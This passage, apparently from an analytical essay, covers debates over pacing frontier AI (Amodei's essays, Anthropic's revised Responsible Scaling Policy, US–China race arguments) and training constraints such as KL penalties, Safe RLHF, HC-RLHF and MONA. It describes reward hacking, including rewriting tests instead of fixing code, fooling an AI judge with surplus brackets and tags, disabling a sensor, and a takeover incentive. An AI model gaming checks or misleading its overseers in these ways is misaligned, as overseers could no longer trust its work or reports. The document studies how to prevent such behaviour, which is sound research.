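In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei gives two reasons for his change of position: the Hugging Face attack and a sharp acceleration since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do show such behaviour. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

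His first step is for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can confirm the company does what it promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

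The steps run roughly from least to most burdensome. One company can give evaluators access without much sacrifice, but rivals would exploit a limit on its progress. Amodei would begin the second step before any law exists. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his reason, that legislation "can take time" while AI advances very quickly.

He also relies on a gentler form of pressure, the race to the top. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This could well raise s<sub>max</sub> for measures that job candidates notice and that cost little. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second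 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which encourages others to race too, and that the standard at the top is still far too low.

### What one company does and what it wants from all

The follow-up essay proposes five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one. A waiting period would restrict how a developer uses a finished model, so it is not a training constraint, but it offers a rare chance to compare the limits a company accepts on its own with those it would accept if they applied to every developer.

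Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90, roughly four to six times as long. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected these measures to cost much.

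The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. Both totals are upper limits, because Anthropic's rule applies only to the newest model and its researchers can still use older ones.

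Anthropic calls its 14 days an experiment and a small first step, so it may be willing to do more. Even so, this view predicts the current gap: the company believes a delay of about a year is needed, but the wait it has so far accepted alone would add up to a few months at most.

If stricter rules have to come from outside, someone must write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that the company proposing the pace is currently in the lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. This criticism concerns safety as well as fairness, because the leading companies would tend to write rules only as strict as they already accept,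 and rules were to be imposed because that level is too low.

### Agreements between countries

Amodei arranges possible agreements with China in four levels, from easiest to hardest. The New Indian Express reports that the first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the last is a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement, which Amodei compares to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* notes that Amodei himself considers an agreement on a pause unlikely.

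He thinks the democracies can slow down without waiting for China, because going from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress gives up little advantage. That depends on how fast their rivals are moving. Suppose self-improvement lets American developers make four months of ordinary progress every month, and they slow to two. If Chinese developers have no such help and make one month of progress per month, the American lead keeps growing. If Chinese developers are also making four months of progress per month, the lead shrinks by two months every month, and a nine-month lead is gone in less than five months.

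Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the second essay, reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. Without an agreement, the democracies could gain the extra year or two only if China slowed down or fell further behind. He therefore wants to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" through controls on chips and measures against the theft and copying of models.

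The New Indian Express says that asking the United States to slow down is in tension with asking it to widen its lead. It cites a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more for an agreement than export controls. By the newspaper's count, however, Amodei's September essay gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing such evidence.

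## The view that constraints will hand the lead to others

Opponents of binding constraints accept that developers face a prisoner's dilemma but doubt that an agreement can solve it. If some parties ignore the agreement, those that keep it are no better off than a developer that adopted the constraint alone. A constraint could then make the world less safe even if it worked perfectly on every model it covered, because it wouldn't cover the most capable models.

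The argument has three parts, and each could be right or wrong independently of the others. A country that keeps the rules may lose to one that breaks them. A careful company that stops may leave the lead to less careful rivals. And large companies may favour safety rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

### A country that keeps the rules

In July 2025 the Chinese government published an action plan that called for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see two motives behind the plan. First, they believe Beijing intends to cheat. American law would make American companies mostly comply with a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite as precedents Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the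 Soviet Union during the Cold War, and China's record on trade agreements. Second, they argue that China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, and would gain by slowing everyone else down.

The claim that China would gain from an agreement to slow down depends on the assumption that it would cheat. If both countries halved their speed, the same lead would take the follower twelve months to cover instead of six. The argument is therefore strongest against agreements that nobody can check.

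The US administration shares Dodge and Hochberg's preference for speed but not all of their suspicion of China. Its 2026 National Defense Strategy holds that "a decent peace" is possible on terms China could accept, a claim Dodge and Hochberg dismiss as having no substance. In June 2026 the administration also restrained an American company when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Dodge and Hochberg report that Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release as a result. A government that wants to win the race can evidently still restrain one of its own leading developers when it sees a specific danger.

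### "The Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the national argument "the Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that every month of extra speed benefits national security more than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. He finds this belief behind a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Abiri asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise, and sets aside whether the two countries ought to cooperate.

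His first objection is that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to figures he takes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. A country that drops its safeguards thus gives up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts months. The figures are old for this field, but Amodei more recently estimated a lead of 6 to 12 months, which is also short.

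A supporter of racing can draw the opposite conclusion. If the lead is only six months, a constraint that delays development by six months eliminates it. And if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, even a short lead might become permanent, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of a decisive advantage. Past leads can't show whether this would happen, because none of them involved rapid self-improvement.

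How the follower keeps up matters more. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and American developers stop for three months. If the Chinese developers progress entirely independently, the gap falls to three months and stays there. If they progress only by copying American models six months late, the gap also falls to three months at first. But they then run out of new models to copy, and six months after the Americans resume, the gap is back to six months. In that case, racing ahead mostly brings both countries to the dangerous capabilities sooner.

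The truth lies somewhere between these extremes. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, which is some evidence for copying. If such copying accounts for much of China's progress, slower American progress would slow China too, which weakens Dodge and Hochberg's own case. Researchers could test this by watching how quickly Chinese models improve after American companies delay a release or make their models harder to copy.

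Abiri also disputes how much safety rules slow innovation. He cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is a fair reason to doubt that every rule is ruinous, but it is little help in judging a constraint that would quadruple the cost of running a model.

His last objection is that racing makes the racing country less secure, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, adds that the belief in a race is itself dangerous. If both governments expect the first country with human-level AI to gain a decisive advantage, neither will stand by while the other develops it. Either might attack data centres, and China might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

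None of this shows that China would keep an agreement, but the case for domestic safeguards doesn't depend on that. A country can suffer a catastrophe from its own models whatever its rivals do.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would fall behind if safety required it. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause if it could not meet the level a model required. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. The pledge left open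 how a model should learn, so it wasn't a training constraint, but a failure to make training safe enough could have triggered it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes how the exception grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

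Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. In the introduction, Anthropic explains that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others carried on, it argues, the least careful companies would "set the pace" and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

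The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The safeguards it already had remain in force. Security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights, which the old policy would have required at a later stage, is now only a recommendation. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates an obligation:

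| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
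| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the situation the introduction warns about, a close race in which one competitor is careless. The appendix gives no figure for a significant lead. The bar for "highly capable" is also high, roughly the point where a model could double the pace of AI progress seen from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases and writes in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but the decision is left to its leadership at the time.

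### The company's reasons

In the announcement that accompanied version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admits that the original policy had not achieved several things it hoped for. The company had expected the thresholds to make it clear when models became dangerous, which would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models eventually passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The federal government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth.

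Cost was the other difficulty. Anthropic had introduced its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, but the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. It cites a report in which RAND, a US research organization, judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. On this account, the limit of what Anthropic would accept alone, s<sub>max</sub>, lay between ASL-3 and the safeguards it expected to need later.

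Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. A strict penalty can make a company's own risk assessments less reliable. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it decided to proceed.

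Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in a Time interview that Futurism quotes. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

### What the critics answered

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. But he complained that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

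The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, shows that the change is more than a clarification, despite the old exception. That exception applied only after a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little further risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic may cross the threshold first. He is glad that the company said so in advance, but expects the reversal to make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments, since a promise to slow down is less credible once the company best known for such promises has withdrawn one.

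Williams and Freund similarly worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. But they came to prefer the new policy because they had never thought a pause was likely, and they considered an honest policy better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

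Other critics blame the developers for the conditions that Anthropic cites. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that the race was "their fault". A commenter on LessWrong argued that Anthropic should be telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable, rather than treating political will as outside its control. Amodei partly did this in September, when he called for the whole industry to slow down.

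### Whether a careful company helps by staying

Anthropic's reasoning assumes that its presence at the frontier makes everyone safer. Suppose a careful company's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 10% chance, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.8% if both companies build their systems and 10% if only the rival does. By building, the careful company therefore reduces the overall danger only if its research or the example it sets brings the rival's risk below about 8.2%.

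The calculation changes if only the first system past some level matters. With an even chance of reaching it first, the careful company would reduce the overall risk from 10% to 6%. But its participation might also make the rival hurry, and if that raised the rival's risk to 18%, the benefit would disappear.

Some evidence suggests that careful companies influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to the RSP within months of its publication, and several governments have since required companies to publish such documents. However, these measures were fairly easy to copy. Nobody has yet seen whether rivals would follow a frontier developer that accepted a long and expensive delay.

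There is also evidence that rivals take the business a company refuses. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios also reports that Anthropic's app topped Apple's download charts in the following days, so the refusal may have won it some customers. But the dispute was about how customers use a finished model, and a pause in training could hurt a company much more.

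The claim that a paused company would lose its ability to do safety research is also questionable, because the company could keep studying and selling its existing models. How long it could pay for the research would depend on how quickly customers left for better models. Sales after a delayed release would help show how quickly that happens.

### Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford

Suspicion about motives grew with the slowdown campaign of 2026. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the campaign a rare moment of agreement between competing AI companies. Anyone who shares Karpf's or Stigler's doubts about industries that shape their own rules would see the agreement itself as a warning sign, because the rules the leading companies agree on may also shut out smaller rivals.

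If security audits, risk reports and outside evaluations cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 25%. The smaller company might leave the market even if its models were just as safe.

The costs of many training constraints instead grow with use. If keeping a model's reasoning readable adds 2% to the cost of running it, the burden is proportionally about the same for large and small developers. The argument therefore applies more strongly to the paperwork and security around a constraint than to the constraint itself.

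Exemptions can reduce the problem. In a footnote to its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. This would protect a start-up far from the frontier, but not a company just behind the leaders, the rival those leaders have most reason to fear. It also would not help a frontier developer of open-weight models. Anthropic wants frontier developers to show that theft of their weights would not make catastrophic harm more likely. A developer that publishes its weights could meet that standard only by showing that the model is harmless without any outside safeguards.

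Companies can also profit from having no rules. Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice persists partly because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability, and notes that OpenAI and Google both used the language of international competition in advice to the US government in 2025. In February a LessWrong commenter complained that people discussing Anthropic's weakened RSP were ignoring its leaders' financial stake in the company, and in September critics questioned Anthropic's reasons for wanting everyone to slow down. A self-interested company might well drop a rule that bound it alone and support one that also bound its rivals, but so might a company that sincerely believed in the collective action problem, so this pattern doesn't show which motive a company has.

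The design of a rule is better evidence of regulatory capture. A compulsory wait before a new model can help build its successor slows the developers with the best models most, as long as weaker developers are exempt. If the wait applies to everyone, it also protects the leaders' positions. Regulators can check for capture by recording what compliance costs developers of different sizes, and how many smaller ones leave the market or stop short of the frontier after a rule takes effect. If many leave and accidents don't become rarer, critics will have a strong case against the rule, whatever its purpose.

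## Limits on rewards and planning horizon: what they prevent and what they cost

People who argue about who should adopt a constraint assume that it works. Researchers have tested two families of constraint closely enough to compare what they prevent with what developers lose by using them. One family limits how far training may change a model, or how much harm its responses may do on average. The other is myopic training, which limits the model's planning horizon to the immediate reward. Most of the language models in these experiments had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the main experiments on horizons used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The results are therefore better evidence of how the constraints work than of what a frontier developer would lose by adopting them in 2026.

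### The penalty for leaving the reference model

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the grader's score minus a charge for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy made before RL began:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r(x, y) is the grader's score, 𝔼 is the average over prompts and responses, and β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its probability under the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, averaged over the model's own responses. If training raises a response's probability from 1% to 50%, the logarithm is about 3.9, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.39 off the reward for that response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice developers spread the penalty over the individual pieces of text and usually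 add the grader's score at the end.

The penalty helps because a learned grader is accurate mainly for responses like the ones it learned from. Without it, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the grader's errors. How much protection it gives follows from the best possible policy under this objective, which has a simple form:

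$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model fixes a faulty program honestly 20 times as often as it rewrites the test. If the grader scores both at 1, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the best policy keeps the ratio at 20 to 1. Now suppose rewriting the test scores 0.5 more, perhaps because honest fixes sometimes fail a check. With β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of rewriting the test over fixing the program by about 2.7, so the honest fix is still about 7 times as likely. With β = 0.1, it multiplies those odds by about 148, so rewriting the test becomes about 7 times as likely as the honest fix.

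The penalty therefore cannot distinguish a hack from an honest answer. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the grader's score alone decides between them. The penalty gives a developer little protection unless the reference model rarely hacks, and some frontier models have hacked rewards in simple gridworlds without any training on the task.

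The same formula shows that the constraint also holds back good responses. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays impossible, however good it is. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but rare responses are still hard to make likely. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training can favour a correct solution over a wrong answer by a factor of at most about 22,000. A correct solution that starts out a million times rarer than the wrong answer will therefore still be at least about 45 times rarer after training.

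### When the penalty pays for itself

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both sides of this bargain. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two kinds of grader. One was a fixed rule that compared the final answer with the correct one and also rewarded the right format. The other was a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Afterwards the models solved these shares of the test problems:

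| | Fixed rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before RL** | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| **No limit** | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| **KL penalty** | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| **Gradient regularization** | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points and made no clear difference to the larger model's. With the AI judge, the larger model did far worse after unrestricted RL than before it, because models in these runs learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and HTML tags. Its score was more than 50 points higher with the penalty, so a developer would want the penalty for commercial reasons alone.

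This fits the move away from KL penalties on tasks with checkable answers. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty on such tasks, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. A developer with a reliable grader gains little from keeping its model close to the reference model and may lose a lot.

The last row of the table shows a different limit on the update, gradient regularization, which subtracts a penalty for the steepness of the objective, measured by the squared length of the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a hack often lies on a sharp peak, where a small change to the response loses most of the reward, whereas honest solutions lie in flatter regions. The penalty steers training away from the peaks without tying the model to its starting point. Gradient regularization did best in all four columns. It needs a second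 gradient calculation, which raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set of runs. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

If this holds for large models, the KL penalty itself causes part of the trade-off seen when it is used. That would support the view that research can produce constraints that reduce performance very little. But the largest model in these experiments had 3 billion parameters, and the theory does not rule out a grader that is wrong over a broad, flat region. For example, a grader that gives every confident answer a high score might reward a whole class of errors that no small change would expose.

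### A limit on average harm

A KL penalty discourages change of every kind. Constrained training measures harm separately and limits only that. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023 on which much later work builds, uses one learned model to score helpfulness, r(x, y), and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness, c(x, y). Training then maximizes the average reward on condition that the average harm stays at or below a limit d:

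$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

A gradient step cannot easily obey a condition of this kind, so developers turn the condition into a price. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \lambda(c(x,y) - d)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

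The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of harm in units of reward. Training adjusts the model to raise this quantity and adjusts λ according to whether the model is over the limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that, for the best policy at a given price, the slope of the problem with respect to λ is the limit minus the average harm. The price should therefore rise while harm is above the limit and fall while it is below:

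$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d))$$

where η is the size of the price step.

In the earlier example of the faulty program, the model admits failure with probability 0.2, rewrites the test with probability 0.5 and fixes the fault with probability 0.3. The grader scores these actions 0, 1 and 1. The cost model assigns 1 unit of harm to rewriting the test and 0 to the other actions, so average harm is 0.5, which is 0.4 above the limit d of 0.1. With η = 2, λ rises from 0 to 0.8.

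The three actions are now worth 0, 0.2 and 1, and their average is 0.4. For a softmax policy, the average gradient for each action is its probability times its value minus the average, which gives −0.08, −0.10 and +0.18. The KL penalty adds nothing yet, because the model has not moved from the reference. With a learning rate of 1, one step changes the probabilities to about 0.19, 0.45 and 0.36. Without the price, the same step would have raised the probability of rewriting the test to 0.53. Harm is still too high after the step, so λ rises again, to about 1.5, and rewriting the test becomes worth less than admitting failure.

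If β is 1, the process settles with the multiplier λ at about 2.5 and probabilities of 0.18, 0.10 and 0.72. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a shadow price, which means that raising the limit on harm by 0.01 would improve the objective by about 0.025. Without the limit, the probabilities would settle at 0.08, 0.57 and 0.34. The limit lowers the average measured reward from 0.92 to 0.82 but more than doubles the share of programs that the model really repairs.

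Some loss of measured reward is unavoidable once the limit has an effect. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from experiments with a KL penalty. A model close to the best policy has to give up some average return to make bad outputs rarer.

The improvement in the example depends on a cost model that recognizes a rewritten test as harmful. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) show in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that such models can be unreliable. In one case, someone writing a novel asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model gave the response a harm score of 0.80 and classed it as unsafe. The researchers think the model reacts to alarming words. They also blame its training data, which consists largely of pairs of responses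 in which people have marked one as more harmful. Five harmless responses produce ten such pairs but only five "safe" labels, so the comparisons can lead the model to class a harmless response as unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues instead train the cost model on labels of safe and unsafe, and they replace the changing penalty weight with a fixed one that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. If rewards never exceed R<sub>max</sub> in size, a weight of at least R<sub>max</sub>/ε keeps the best policy within ε of the limit. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the weight would have to be at least 100, although they used a moderate fixed weight in practice. People preferred their model's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses faulty measures differently,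 by training the model to do well under the worst of a set of plausible measures. This protects the model only against errors that the set includes.

A developer can also apply the penalty without changing the model. The 2026 method of Chittepu and colleagues estimates λ from a small set of prompts, has the frozen model write several complete responses, and picks the one with the highest value of r − λc. The best version performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. But it moves the expense from training to use, since choosing from 16 responses means paying to generate all 16 every time a customer asks a question.

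### Why a safe average can hide a disaster

In Safe RLHF, harmful responses tend to have positive cost scores and harmless ones negative scores, and the average score must not exceed zero. If a model gives 99 harmless responses that score −1 and one set of weapon instructions that scores +50, the average is −0.49 and the model passes. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method also limits harm only on average. A limit on every response would depend on the worst response the model could write, and they expect training against that worst case to be brittle.

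*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the same problem in a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. A model can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people drive on a wide road, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. If hazards occupy one moment in 100,000, a loss of 10 points on each of them lowers the average by only 0.0001. A gain of 0.001 on ordinary roads would more than offset that loss.

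Their remedy is to write many separate requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark, so that good ordinary driving can't make up for a failure to avoid hazards. They also work out how much testing it would take to learn whether success extends to requirements the model did not train on. To estimate the difference between performance on training requirements and on new ones to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, where the worst violation counts as 1, their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples. To estimate it to within 0.01, the method needs about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples. A more efficient method needs 100 times as many examples for this tenfold gain in precision, instead of 1,000 times as many. They leave open the problem of writing requirements that capture what people want.

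### High-confidence guarantees

An ordinary constrained method may also miss its limit on the average, because it judges the model on a finite sample of prompts. Seldonian algorithms add a guarantee about this. The developer chooses a tolerated probability of failure, δ, and the algorithm has to satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{the returned model's average harm is at most } d) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets aside part of the prompts. It trains a candidate on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which makes the candidate more likely to pass later. It then runs the candidate on the prompts it set aside and calculates an upper bound on the true average harm:

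$$U = \bar{c} + t \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the harm in the test, m is the number of test prompts, and t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ. If U is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The upper bound's margin above the measured average shrinks only with the square root of the number of test prompts, so a model close to the limit needs far more data to pass. Suppose the limit is 0, the candidate model's average harm is −0.2, the standard deviation is 3 and δ is 0.1. With 100 prompts, the upper bound is about +0.19, and the algorithm rejects the model even though it is within the limit. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is −0.08, and the model passes. About 370 prompts would be just enough. A model whose average was −0.02, ten times closer to the limit, would need about 37,000.

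For models well inside the limit, the downside is modest. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues set aside 4,000 prompts for the safety test and trained on 72,000. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, from 0 down to −12. Both produced safe models at the three looser limits, but only HC-RLHF did so at −9 and −12. The extra strictness didn't make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. However, the researchers ran the experiment only once at each limit, so luck may account for some of the difference.

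They also ran the full procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ at 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment gives no evidence about how well the test does its job of stopping bad candidates.

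The guarantee covers only the average, so the model that wrote weapon instructions once in 100 responses could pass with high confidence. The guarantee also depends on the cost model's scores and assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt as those in the data, but jailbreak prompts are deliberately different.

### Training for the next step only

All these methods fail if the grader or the cost model cannot recognize the harm. In January 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method for that case. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, begin with reward hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have reported. Each step may look harmless to an overseer. Ordinary RL can still discover the whole plan, because it reinforces each action for the rewards that follow:

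$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E} \sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t} \, r(s_j, \pi(s_j)) \right)$$

The expression after the plus sign is the expected value of all later rewards up to the last step, T. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes it and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \right)$$

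Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to take an action that won't help until much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why the action is a good idea.

An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary RL agent, when it acts, has this incentive over the current state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has it only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, because later rewards no longer appear in what it maximizes. A MONA agent would therefore have nothing to gain from preparing a takeover that would raise its reward only 50 steps later,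 the danger for which Cohen and colleagues would ban long-term planning agents. It would still gain from misleading the overseer about its current step.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three artificial tasks. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether training credited earlier actions with later rewards.

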